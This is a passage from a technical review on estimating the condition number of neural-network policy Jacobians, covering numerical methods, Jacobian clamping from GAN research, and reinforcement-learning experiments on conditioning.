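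The smallest singular value is much harder to get this way. Suppose J has singular values 10, 0.2 and 0.1. Power iteration finds the 10 almost immediately, because each round shrinks the next direction's share by a factor of 2,500. To find the 0.1, one can run power iteration on σ₁²I − JJᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue comes from the smallest singular value of J. But the two largest eigenvalues are 99.99 and 99.96, and separating them to the same 1% takes about 15,000 rounds. Inverse iteration needs far fewer rounds, but each one requires solving a linear system with JJᵀ.

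This difficulty is general. *A Preconditioned Hybrid SVD Method for Computing Accurately Singular Triplets* (2014) explains that squaring the singular values widens the relative gaps between the largest ones and narrows those between the smallest. Methods faster than the one above can still converge slowly when the smallest values are close together. Odena and colleagues said they did not penalise the condition number directly in training because the smallest eigenvalue is difficult to estimate, and they used a finite-difference shortcut instead. For measuring κ after training, 700 reverse passes per observation are probably the better choice, since they give every singular value and leave no doubt about convergence.

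### Why not to form JJᵀ

The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which has only 18 rows and 18 columns for the Atari policy. But the condition number of JJᵀ is κ², because its eigenvalues are σᵢ². For the example matrix A, with singular values 10 and 0.1, this is 10,000 instead of 100.

Squaring matters because computers round. Single precision, the usual format for small networks, changes a number by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size each time it rounds. Nick Higham's *Seven Sins of Numerical Linear Algebra* (2022) has a two-by-two example of the damage, which for a policy's Jacobian becomes

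J = [[1, 0.0001], [1, 0]], JJᵀ = [[1.00000001, 1], [1, 1]].

The true κ is 20,000. In single precision, however, 1.00000001 rounds to 1, which removes the second input's only contribution to JJᵀ. All four entries of JJᵀ are then equal, and κ appears to be infinite.

Wu, Romero and Stathopoulos (2016), in *PRIMME_SVDS*, give general error estimates for the two routes. If ε is the rounding error, the relative error in the smallest singular value can be about κ²ε through the squared matrix, but only about κε for methods that avoid squaring. In single precision that gives:

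| True κ | Possible error in σ_m through JJᵀ | Possible error in σ_m from J directly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 4,000 | about 100% | 0.02% |
| 20,000 | no correct digits | 0.1% |

Forming JJᵀ loses almost no accuracy in the largest singular value, so power iteration can safely multiply by J and Jᵀ in turn. A QR factorisation of Jᵀ can shrink a wide Jacobian without forming that product. It factors Jᵀ into a matrix with orthonormal columns and an m × m matrix R, which has the same singular values as J.

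A direct decomposition can't correct errors already in J, including rounding errors from the differentiation passes. Running a small policy in double precision, where the rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶, avoids most of these errors with little extra computation. Large policies often run in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, one such format, the rounding error is up to 0.4%, so any κ above about 250 could be mostly an effect of rounding.

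Squaring also affects comparisons between papers. Odena and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the condition number of JᵀJ and found values from about 12 to 20 for a network that draws digits. The logarithms for J itself would be half as large, about 6 to 10.

### Random projections and the Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm, which sets the average response to random noise, is easier to estimate than κ. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random direction u of length 1 in the space of outputs and run one reverse pass to get Jᵀu. The averaging argument from the previous section, applied to the m outputs, then gives

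‖J‖_F² = m × the average of ‖Jᵀu‖².

The paper's sampling formula omits the factor m, although the algorithm below the formula includes it. Without this factor, the estimate for the Go1 would be twelve times too small.

The correct value for the matrix A is 100.01, but a single projection can give anything from 0.02 to 200, depending on the direction of u. With B, the matrix from the previous section whose two singular values are both 7.07, every projection gives exactly 100. Uneven singular values therefore make the estimate noisier. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of one projection is at most 2(m − 1)/(m + 2) times the squared mean. For the Go1, this bound allows a standard deviation of up to 125% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% could take 157 projections, while twelve passes would give the exact answer.

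The method makes more sense in training, where errors partly cancel across a batch. Using batches of 100 digit images, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between networks trained with one projection per image and those trained with the exact norm. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as training without it. Cui and colleagues, however, report that the variance of random projections reduces performance. One algorithm in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) puts the random vectors on the input side, which is closer to simulating sensor noise.

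For a policy with hundreds of outputs, it may be most practical to compute σ₁ with the Lanczos algorithm and estimate ‖J‖_F with random projections. These give the ratio of worst-case to typical gain, σ₁√n/‖J‖_F, without having to compute the smallest singular value.

### Units and observation normalisation

Suppose a policy has two outputs and two observation entries, the height of the body in metres and its tilt in radians, and that its Jacobian is

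J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The singular values are 3 and 1, so κ = 3, and the most sensitive direction is an equal mixture of height and tilt. Now record the height in millimetres and adjust the policy's first layer so that the robot behaves exactly as before. One millimetre has a thousandth of the effect of one metre, so the first column shrinks by a factor of 1,000:

J = [[0.002, 1], [0.001, 2]].

The singular values are now about 2.24 and 0.0013, and κ is about 1,667. The most sensitive direction is now almost entirely tilt. Changing units can also lower κ, for example from 1,000 to 1 if the original Jacobian is [[2000, 0], [0, 2]]. For a Jacobian with at least as many columns as rows, rescaling the columns can multiply or divide κ by at most the ratio of the largest scale factor to the smallest, which is 1,000 here.

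Mechanical engineers know this problem well because they have long used the condition number of a different Jacobian, which relates a robot's joint speeds to the motion of its hand or platform. *Dimensionally Homogeneous Jacobian using Extended Selection Matrix for Performance Evaluation and Optimization* (2023) compares the same mechanism in millimetres and metres and finds a large difference in κ, so a designer could mistake a change of units for an improvement in the robot. *Achieving Unit-Consistent Pseudo-Inverse-based Path-Planning for Redundant Incommensurate Robotic Manipulators* (2023) uses a decomposition that first separates the scale of every row and column, so that the remaining singular values don't depend on the units.

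That makes κ reproducible but ignores the size of the sensor errors. For studying sensor noise, it is more natural to multiply each column by the standard deviation of that sensor's error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a perturbation of length 1 is then equally plausible in every direction. This scaling removes sensors without noise. Normalised readings are better units for studying an adversary who can change every normalised reading by the same amount.

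Many policies normalise their observations internally, subtracting a running mean from each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. One can differentiate with respect to the observation before or after this step. Each column of the first Jacobian is the corresponding column of the second divided by that entry's standard deviation, so the two generally have different values of κ.

Tommaselli and colleagues had to account for this because only one of their two network designs, SimBa, normalised its inputs. Their main measure was effective rank, which counts the directions that carry the response and is computed from the same singular values as κ. They compared states with at most one foot on the ground and states with at least three. In shared standardised units, the rank was higher in the first group by 1.36 for SimBa and by 0.11 for the plain networks. For the same policies in raw units,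 the differences were 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap between the two designs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.23).

κ also depends on how the outputs are scaled relative to each other. The Go1's single factor of 0.2 doesn't affect κ, but a different factor for each joint would. A steering angle and a throttle setting have no natural common unit, so the κ of a driving policy that outputs both depends on how the engineers scaled them.

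### Scores instead of probabilities

A policy with discrete actions usually turns its scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The Jacobian of these probabilities always has a zero singular value. Even if we discard it and use the next one, the softmax still hides sensitivity when the policy is confident. With two actions at 99% and 1%, a small change in the difference between the logits changes each probability by only about a hundredth as much. The gain approaches zero as the policy becomes more confident, as it does for the saturated tanh outputs in the previous section.

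Hoffman and colleagues therefore differentiate the logits. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared the two options as training penalties on a small set of digit images and found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better.

Raw logits can also mislead because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a game-playing policy has two buttons with logits 50b + y and 50b − y, where b is the brightness of the screen and y is the position of a ball. The Jacobian has a κ of 50 and the logits are most sensitive to brightness, but brightness has no effect on which button the policy presses. Subtracting the mean of the logits removes the brightness term, leaving y and −y.

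The centred logits sum to zero, so their Jacobian again has one singular value that is exactly zero. We can discard it because it corresponds only to shifting all the logits equally, which has no effect on the policy. With 18 actions, κ is then the largest singular value divided by the seventeenth. The same correction works for agents that score each action by its predicted return and choose the highest-scoring one.

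### From one state to many

κ varies with the observation, so reporting a single number for the whole policy means summarising κ over many states. The mean is a bad summary because one extreme value can dominate it. If κ is 10 in 99 states and a million in the hundredth, the mean is about 10,000, which is far from κ in every state. Odena and colleagues averaged log κ instead, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Quantiles of log κ, such as the median and the 95th percentile, also show the spread, and they still work if κ is infinite in a few states.

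Some researchers average the Jacobians and then decompose the result. This can give a different answer from decomposing each Jacobian separately, because opposite responses cancel in the average. In the table, diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| J in state 1 | J in state 2 | κ in each state | Average J | κ of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 1) | diag(−10, 1) | 10 | diag(0, 1) | infinite |
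| diag(10, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 10) | 100 | diag(5.05, 5.05) | 1 |

In the first row, a policy that responds strongly to the first reading in both states appears not to respond to it. In the second, a policy whose response is very uneven in both states appears perfectly even. An averaged Jacobian describes the part of the response that the states have in common, which may be interesting in itself. Tommaselli and colleagues average over 64 states in their comparison of foot contacts, although their training logs also record the ranks of individual states.

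Averaging JᵀJ instead can reveal a fixed perturbation that does harm in many states, because squared gains can't cancel. The square root of the average's largest eigenvalue is the highest root-mean-square gain of any fixed perturbation. It is 10 in the first row and 7.07 in the second, where each state is most sensitive to a different reading.

The choice of states also affects the result. Tommaselli and colleagues ran each policy on 4,096 simulated robots for 550 control steps, ignored the first 300 steps, and then kept every fifth state. They also discarded states within 50 steps of a reset. This sample represents normal walking fairly but leaves out the moments just after a robot starts. Two policies will also visit different states, so evaluating both on a shared set as well would help separate differences between the networks from differences in the states visited.

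### The procedure in pseudocode

The version below assumes that the policy has at least as many inputs as outputs. It also records σ₁ and the Frobenius norm, which come from the same decomposition and measure the Jacobian's scale, which κ omits. For 2,000 states, it takes 24,000 reverse passes for the Go1 and 36,000 for the Atari player.

```
given: policy f with m outputs
       observations x from the policy's own runs
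       scale s[j] for each observation entry j

for each observation x:
    run f on x in double precision, in evaluation mode
    for i = 1 to m:
        J[i, :] = reverse pass from output i    # logits if discrete
    multiply each column j of J by s[j]
    r = m
    if the actions are discrete:
        subtract from each column of J its own mean
        r = m - 1
    sigma = singular values of J, largest first  # do not form J Jᵀ
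    if sigma[1] = 0:
        record "no response"; go to the next observation
    if sigma[r] < 1e-12 * sigma[1]:
        record log10(kappa) as "above 12"
    else:
        record log10(sigma[1] / sigma[r])
    record sigma[1] and the Frobenius norm of J

report the median, 5th and 95th percentiles of each quantity,
the number of "no response" states, the scales s,
the outputs used and how the states were chosen
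```

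## The cheap two-batch estimate and what it measures

Asadulaev, Stein and colleagues first applied conditioning to reinforcement-learning agents in *Jacobian Policy Optimizations* (2019). They gave a policy two batches of observations, the second a slightly perturbed copy of the first, and calculated what they called a condition number from how far the outputs moved, without computing any singular values. This takes very little compute, but it measures the policy's average gain and would barely change if κ went from 100 to 100,000. The method came from work on image generators, which in turn drew on research into training very deep networks.

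### Dynamical isometry

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, studied how to set a network's weights before training. Training sends error signals backwards through the layers, which multiplies them by Jᵀ. If most singular values of J are well below 1, the signals fade, and if most are well above 1, they explode. The usual remedy was to choose random weights that make the mean squared singular value 1. An error signal then keeps its length on average, but the network may still stretch signals in some directions and nearly erase them in others. Dynamical isometry is the stronger property that all singular values lie close to 1.

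For example, a Jacobian with singular values of 1.41 and 0.01 has a mean squared singular value of about 1, but its κ is 141. Isometry rules out such a large κ. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that if every singular value is within ε of 1, then κ is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 1.22 for ε = 0.1.

The difference between the two properties grows with depth. Pennington and colleagues calculated that in wide ReLU networks with random orthogonal weight matrices, scaled to keep the mean squared singular value at 1, the variance of the squared singular values is roughly the number of layers. With 200 layers, their standard deviation is about 14. Deep ReLU networks therefore can't have dynamical isometry, although tanh networks can. In an experiment with 200-layer networks that classified small photographs, every network started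 with a mean squared singular value of 1, but the most isometric tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network.

That is good evidence about how fast very deep networks train, but it has little bearing on how a policy responds to sensor errors, and the policies of Asadulaev and colleagues had only two hidden layers. Recent work still uses isometry mainly to study training. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) defines it as a mean of 1 with vanishing variance, and *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tracks κ and effective rank in networks that learn one task after another.

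Asadulaev and colleagues wrote that a network can achieve isometry by having a mean squared singular value of order 1. This condition is weaker than isometry, and it is roughly what the two-batch method measures.

### Jacobian clamping

Odena and colleagues took up Pennington's suggestion that the whole distribution of singular values matters, and applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that learns to tell these images from real ones. Training is unreliable, and a failed generator may produce only a few kinds of image.

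They wanted to find out whether better conditioning would make the generators better. Their shortcut, Jacobian clamping, avoids estimating the smallest singular value and instead compares outputs on a batch and a perturbed copy. For a policy f and an observation x with n entries, it works as follows:

1. Draw n independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescale them to get a perturbation δ of length ε.
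2. Run the network on x and on x + δ.
3. Compute Q = ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖.
4. Add the penalty L = (max(Q, λ_max) − λ_max)² + (min(Q, λ_min) − λ_min)² to the training loss.

Odena and colleagues used λ_max = 20, λ_min = 1 and ε = 1. The penalty is zero when Q is between 1 and 20. It is 9 for Q = 23 and 0.25 for Q = 0.5. Since Q can't be negative, the penalty never exceeds 1 when Q is below 1, but it has no limit when Q is above 20.

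Measuring Q doubles the batch size but requires no derivatives with respect to the input, so for the 700-output policy in the previous section, one extra run of the network replaces 700 reverse passes. The method also works on a policy whose internals are inaccessible.

Odena and colleagues chose the limits of 1 and 20 by recording Q during ordinary training of generators and finding a range that contained most of the values from the runs with good scores. They considered this an advantage, because few techniques come with a procedure for setting their own parameters. But it also means the limits have no special significance for a policy, whose inputs and outputs have different units. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) warns that a low λ_max can make a generator unresponsive to its input, and that a high λ_min can stop it from treating large regions of inputs alike. The second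 problem seems worse for policies, which often should ignore part of their input.

The published pseudocode divides by ‖δ‖, which could mean the length of one perturbation or of the whole batch of perturbations. If it means the whole batch, a single Q pools the squared gains of all the states, so one very sensitive state can go unnoticed among many insensitive ones.

### What Q estimates

For small ε, Q is the gain in one random direction. The averaging argument used earlier for random noise gives its mean square over all directions:

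average of Q² = ‖J‖_F²/n.

This depends on the Frobenius norm and the number of inputs, but not on κ. The table shows how clamping with limits of 1 and 20 would treat the example matrices A, B and C, which have three inputs and two outputs.

| Jacobian | Singular values | κ | Root-mean-square Q | Share of directions with a penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0.1 | 100 | 5.8 | 10% | 0.03 |
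| B | 7.07 and 7.07 | 1 | 5.8 | 1% | 0.002 |
| C | 0.1 and 0.001 | 100 | 0.058 | 100% | 0.90 |

C is by far the least sensitive of the three, but it incurs a penalty in every direction. Its highest gain is 0.1, so training would have to raise its response at least tenfold to avoid the penalty. A is C with its outputs multiplied by 100. The two have the same κ, but A's average penalty is about thirty times smaller, so whether a policy passes the test can depend on how an engineer scaled the actions.

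The penalty favours B slightly over A. But if the 0.1 in A were 0.0001, κ would rise from 100 to 100,000 while the root-mean-square Q would fall only from 5.7738 to 5.7735, a change too small to detect with any realistic number of random steps.

A random step also becomes a poor test of the largest singular value as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the Go1 policy, with its 48 inputs, had one singular value of 30 and eleven negligible ones. Its worst-case gain would be 30, above the upper limit of 20, but its root-mean-square Q would be only 4.3. A random direction would give a Q above 20 about once in six million draws. For the root-mean-square Q to reach 20, the largest singular value would have to be about 139.

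Wang and Ponce (2021) calculated how much the gain varies between random directions in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*. For a network with n inputs, the variance of the squared gain Q² is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the n squared singular values, including zeros for the null space. This factor is less than 1% for BigGAN, an image generator with 256 inputs. BigGAN's squared singular values spanned more than six orders of magnitude, but its squared gains in random directions had a standard deviation of less than one. Wang and Ponce call this an "illusion of isotropy".

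The lower limit causes a different problem for policies. A generator has fewer inputs than outputs, so if all its singular values are between 1 and 20, Q is between 1 and 20 in every direction. Odena and colleagues describe this range of singular values as the rough aim of their penalty. A policy usually has more inputs than outputs, and much of a random step falls in its null space. If a policy scores six buttons from an 84 × 84 pixel image and all six singular values are 20, the highest value allowed, its root-mean-square Q is 20 × √(6/7,056) = 0.58. This is below the lower limit of 1, so the penalty would push the gain up further. For this policy to have a root-mean-square Q of 1, its worst-case gain must be at least 34.

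A random step also doesn't distinguish useful directions from ones the network should be insensitive to. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) tested a random-direction penalty on networks that generate images by removing noise. At one strength, the penalty made the images worse than using no penalty, apparently by weakening useful responses. The best results came from combining the penalty with a second term that strengthened responses in the directions useful for reconstructing clean images.

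All this assumes that ε is small. The step of ε = 1 used for the generators was fairly large, since a typical random input with 64 entries has length 8. Q measures the actual change in the output over that step, which may differ a lot from the gain given by the Jacobian.

An earlier example had outputs tanh(5x₁) and tanh(500x₂) at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.01. The Jacobian's largest singular value was 5, even though a perturbation of 0.02 could reverse the sign of the second output. With three observation entries and ε = 0.02, a quarter of random steps reverse that sign, and each gives a Q above 50. The two-batch test is more informative than an exact κ for this kind of fragility, but it works only if ε is close to the size of the expected errors.

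Very small steps cause rounding problems. In single precision, with an output near 1, a gain of 1 and a step ε of one millionth, the rounding error can be 6% of the output change. In bfloat16, a step of 0.001 may produce no visible change.

### The image-generator experiments

Odena and colleagues first trained ten GANs on handwritten digits that differed only in their random starting weights. In about half the runs, κ rose quickly and stayed high or kept rising, and in the others it rose and then fell. The four runs with the lowest κ also had the four best scores on both measures of image quality. One run moved from the badly conditioned group to the well-conditioned one during training, and its scores improved. Their κ is the square of the one used here, which doesn't change the ranking.

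They then drew 360 images from each of the ten generators and used a classifier to count how often each digit appeared. The number of images of a generator's rarest digit had a correlation of −0.86 with its average log κ. The badly conditioned generators often produced no images of some digit. With only ten generators, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.50 to −0.97. Much of the correlation probably comes from the split into a good and a bad group.

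To test for cause and effect, they repeated the training with Jacobian clamping, again with ten runs per dataset:

| Dataset | Clamped runs in the well-conditioned group |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 9 of 10 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 10 of 10 |

Clamping improved the average score and made the runs more alike, but did not improve the best score. In the one failed run, the penalty had not kept Q within its limits, and κ was high. Odena and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that clamping helps through its effect on conditioning.

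A further test used a more advanced GAN that normally trains its second network five times for each update of the generator. When this was cut to once, training collapsed without clamping but succeeded with it, in less than half the usual time. With five updates, clamping made the score slightly worse.

Clamping clearly helped these generators, but it is less clear that κ was the reason. Odena and colleagues call the method "slightly flawed" as a test because it does not directly penalise the condition number, but in the next subsection they write that it "directly controls" the condition number. They report in their appendix that, at least on the digits, the largest singular values were distinctly lower in the well-behaved runs. A penalty on large Q might lower those values by limiting the average gain, and κ could then fall as a side effect. Training with only the upper limit would help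 separate the two explanations.

They also built a bad generator with good conditioning. It took 64 numbers as input, and they trained it to memorise 10,000 images, half of which were copies of the same handwritten 4. Given new random inputs, it mostly produced indistinct fours and nines. Its classifier score (higher is better) was 2.22 on new inputs and 4.95 on the inputs it had memorised. Yet its κ was lower than that of the good GANs. They suggest that the link between conditioning and quality may come from the way GANs train and may not hold for generators in general.

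Wang and Ponce found the reverse, good generators with bad conditioning. They examined several well-known image generators, including BigGAN and StyleGAN, and in each one the squared singular values spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a κ between about 300 and 100,000. In BigGAN, ten of the 256 input directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the singular values became more even. Training had therefore worsened the conditioning, presumably because some changes to an image matter much more than others. They measured image changes with a perceptual distance, but plain pixel differences gave very similar results.

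These findings can be consistent with Odena's, which came from comparing repeated runs of the same design. Within one design, an unusually high κ may be a symptom of failed training even if successful generators of other designs also have a high κ. A more basic limitation for policies is that the GAN experiments measured image quality and variety, so they provide no direct evidence on whether clamping protects a network against errors in its input.

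*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, followed Odena and colleagues in looking for an early sign of training collapse, but used different statistics. The most informative were the top three singular values of each weight matrix.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, replaced the fixed limits of clamping with a running average. They draw a random direction y in the space of images, compute Jᵀy in one reverse pass, and penalise

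(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²,

where a is the running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. No one has to choose a target gain, and the penalty does not push a generator with a low gain towards a fixed minimum. Karras and colleagues prove that with many inputs the penalty is smallest when all the singular values are equal. In practice, the singular values moved closer together but remained unequal. Wang and Ponce's formula offers an explanation, since the lengths vary little between random directions even when the singular values are very uneven. The effect on image quality was mixed. The standard error score, for which lower is better, went from 4.38 to 4.34 for faces but from 2.83 to 3.43 for cars.

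### Improving the estimate

Using several random directions at each state improves the estimate and takes little extra compute. With a single direction, an unusual Q may come from the state or from the direction, and there is no way to tell which from the data. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) estimated that the Frobenius norm of one StyleGAN2 generator averaged about 80 across inputs, with a standard deviation of about 17, so differences between states can be considerable. To check whether there are enough directions, one can split them into two groups and compare the results, as *RB-LDC* (2026) recommends for a related estimate.

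The variation of Q between directions contains extra information. Let M be the mean of Q² at one state and V its variance. Rearranging Wang and Ponce's formula gives

N = n / (1 + (n + 2)V/(2M²)),

which equals (σ₁² + … + σ_m²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_m⁴). N is 1 if a single direction dominates the response and m if all m singular values are equal. It is about 1 for A and C and 2 for B, so it separates A from B, which the mean of Q² cannot do. Pennington and colleagues used N/m to follow conditioning during training.

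N and the Frobenius norm together also limit the worst-case gain:

‖J‖_F/√N ≤ σ₁ ≤ ‖J‖_F/N^(1/4).

For a Frobenius norm of 10 and N = 4, the largest singular value is between 5 and 7.1. But N contains almost no information about the smallest singular value, so it can't replace κ. Estimating N well also takes many directions. For the Go1, the standard deviation of Q² would be 35% of its mean if all twelve singular values were equal and 137% if one dominated. Telling these two cases apart might take a few dozen directions, while twelve reverse passes would give N exactly.

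The estimate of N depends on how one draws the directions. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) uses a single vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, because the average of ‖Jv‖² is then exactly ‖J‖_F². For the matrix A, every such vector gives 100.01. This is ideal for estimating the Frobenius norm, but the zero variance would make N come out as 3, the number of inputs, instead of 1. Estimating N requires directions spread evenly over the sphere, like those in the clamping algorithm.

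In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) train networks to simulate physical systems. One version of their method avoids the second batch by using consecutive states of a trajectory as the two inputs. Consecutive observations from a robot's log could be used the same way, but the estimate would then measure how the policy responds to the robot's own movement, which it should respond to. Sensor errors may change the observations in quite different directions.

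For policies with many more inputs than outputs, drawing the random directions on the output side may be better, as Hoffman and colleagues do to estimate the Frobenius norm. For an output direction u of length 1, ‖Jᵀu‖ lies between the smallest and largest of the m singular values, so the null space no longer lowers the result. For the policy with six buttons and singular values of 20, every direction would give exactly 20, whereas the root-mean-square Q was 0.58. Limits of 1 and 20 would then at least match the range they are supposed to enforce.

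If the worst case is the main concern, power iteration is a better use of the passes. It can start from the random direction already drawn for Q. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applied it to a network whose full Jacobian was too large to build, and the estimate of σ₁ met the convergence criterion in 98.6% of 1,100 cases.

*MIMFlow* (2026) estimates κ itself without building the Jacobian. It uses power iteration for the largest singular value. For the smallest, it repeatedly solves linear systems with the matrix JᵀJ + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Each system takes many forward and reverse passes. The network is an invertible image generator, and κ is a natural measure for it because the method runs the network backwards. A policy with more inputs than outputs would need JJᵀ instead, since the null space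 makes the smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ zero. Both versions lose accuracy because they square the singular values.

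## Experiments on conditioning in reinforcement-learning agents

Only one research group, Arip Asadulaev and three colleagues, seems to have tested whether conditioning matters for a reinforcement-learning policy. In work published in several versions in 2019 and 2020, they found that better-conditioned policies often earned more reward. But their measure of conditioning wasn't the condition number κ, and the preprint and workshop versions contain no test of how perturbed observations affect trained policies.

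The 2019 preprint *Jacobian Policy Optimizations* was about Atari games. In *Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application*, Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) moved on to simulated robots and a platform game. They presented it at a machine-learning workshop in July 2020, and a journal article came out the same year.

### What they meant by conditioning

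Asadulaev and colleagues define conditioning differently in the preprint and workshop versions of the second paper. In the preprint, it is how much a function's output can change for a small change in its input, which is roughly the absolute condition number, σ₁. In the workshop version, it is how close a network is to dynamical isometry, which they describe as distances between outputs matching distances between inputs.

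The same policy can be well conditioned by one definition and badly conditioned by the other. Suppose a policy has as many outputs as inputs and multiplies every input by 0.01. Its κ is 1, the best possible value. It hardly reacts to errors, so it is very well conditioned by the first definition, but it is far from isometry, so it is badly conditioned by the second.

The experiments plot a quantity called ψ, which is closer to the second definition. It is the Jacobian-clamping penalty applied to a policy, with the limits of 1 and 20 taken unchanged from the work on image generators. ψ is zero if the measured gain Q is within the limits, and otherwise it is the squared distance from Q to the nearer limit. A low ψ counts as good conditioning. A ψ of 0.25 can mean a gain of 0.5 or 20.5, so a plot of ψ doesn't always show whether a policy is too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Only values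 above 1 are unambiguous, because they require a gain above 21.

### Atari and the clip width

The 2019 preprint used ψ to modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clips this ratio to a range around 1. Tommaselli and colleagues, for example, used a clip width of 0.2, so if an action that turned out well had a probability of 10% under the old policy, raising it above 12% does not further improve the objective. This discourages large policy changes based on one batch of experience.

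Jacobian Policy Optimization (JPO) replaces the fixed clip width with one based on ψ. Another version keeps the width fixed and adds ψ to the training loss as a penalty. The table gives some of the average scores over the last 100 episodes, after 10 million steps of training.

| Game | PPO | JPO, clip width | JPO, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 23,310 | 32,009 | 46,844 |
| Chopper Command | 3,516 | 7,368 | 3,944 |
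| Road Runner | 25,076 | 8,291 | 38,907 |
| Breakout | 275 | 329 | 152 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 20.0 | 15.1 |
| Kangaroo | 9,929 | 4,406 | 600 |
| Atlantis | 2,311,815 | 571,145 | 753,534 |

The clip-width version beat PPO in 18 of 48 games, the penalty version in 16, and a second clipping variant in only 4. Asadulaev and colleagues report that JPO was more sample-efficient than PPO on average, but its final scores were mostly lower. The PPO scores came from earlier publications, so differences in code may explain some of the gaps.

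The researchers tested JPO with perturbations of length ε from 1 to 10 and found it "very sensitive" to ε. Their explanation was that a policy may ignore small noise, and that this varies between games. They suggested choosing ε separately for each game. For an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, a perturbation of length ε changes a typical pixel by ε/168. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 1.5 of the 255 grey levels for ε = 1 and 15 for ε = 10.

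There may be a simpler explanation. The policy's output is written as π(S), which for a game normally means the action probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities is at most √2, so when ε = 10 the measured gain can't exceed 0.14, and ψ lies between 0.74 and 1 for every policy. When ε = 1, ψ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If π(S) does mean probabilities, changing ε would change the clip width even if the policy stayed the same.

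### Four sets of hyperparameters

In 2020 the group looked at whether policies that earn less reward are also worse conditioned. They trained PPO on four tasks in the PyBullet simulator: Humanoid, Hopper, Ant and Reacher. For each task they used the standard hyperparameters and three altered sets designed to give worse policies. The changes affected the discount factor and how the algorithm estimates future rewards, but not the policy's learning rate. They used three random seeds for each combination of task and hyperparameters and trained ten agents per seed, for a total of 480 agents.

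On Humanoid, the best-performing policy had the lowest ψ. With one of the altered sets, ψ fell as the reward rose sharply. On Ant, Asadulaev and colleagues saw no clear connection, although two of the less successful sets were further from the target range. They concluded that policies with lower rewards generally have "less optimal conditioning", but gave no correlation or other statistic to support this.

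Even on Humanoid, reward and conditioning may have improved together simply because the agent was learning. Programmers often give a policy's output layer very small weights at the start of training. Tommaselli and colleagues did this in one of their two network designs, scaling the weights so that the initial actions were close to zero. Such a policy hardly responds to its observations, so Q is near 0 and ψ is near 1. As it learns to act on its observations, Q rises towards 1 and ψ falls. A falling ψ would then mean that the policy was becoming more sensitive to observation errors. Plotting Q would have shown whether this was happening.

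The more successful policies also often had a lower ψ from the first training steps. If early ψ predicted which runs would do badly, engineers could stop those runs early. However, the curves compare different hyperparameters and average over all 30 agents, so ψ may only have distinguished between the settings. A better test would check whether early ψ predicts which of the 30 agents with the same settings will do well.

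### Training with ψ as a penalty

The next experiment added ψ to the training of PPO and of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that also limits how much each update changes the policy. Asadulaev and colleagues print the PPO objective as

L_CLIP + c₁ψ − c₂L_VF + c₃S, with c₁ = 0.001.

PPO maximises this objective, so L_VF, the error in the predicted returns, has a minus sign, while S, the randomness of the policy, has a plus sign because some randomness helps exploration. The plus sign before c₁ψ would therefore reward bad conditioning. This is probably a printing mistake, because the paper calls ψ a penalty and describes adding it to the policy loss. Programs usually minimise a loss, so a plus sign would be correct there. Without the code, one can't be certain which sign was used in the experiments.

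The weight is also very small. If the policy responds too weakly, ψ is at most 1 and the penalty is at most 0.001. At a gain of 50, the penalty would be 0.9. The penalty may therefore have had little effect except on policies with very high gains.

They trained 30 agents per task for 5 million steps. The table shows the mean reward over the last 100 updates.

| Task | PPO | PPO with penalty | TRPO | TRPO with penalty |
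|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 73.1 | 73.2 | 165.6 | 245.8 |
| Hopper | 106.8 | 18.6 | 1,697.0 | 2,001.2 |
| Ant | 414.1 | 294.8 | 1,376.8 | 1,379.4 |
| Reacher | −13.5 | −7.4 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| Double pendulum | 4,534.9 | 4,978.4 | 6,993.6 | 8,213.8 |
| Walker | 55.1 | 74.2 | 892.4 | 1,013.5 |
| Humanoid Flag | 43.6 | 38.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.9 | 941.2 | 1,795.3 | 1,843.3 |

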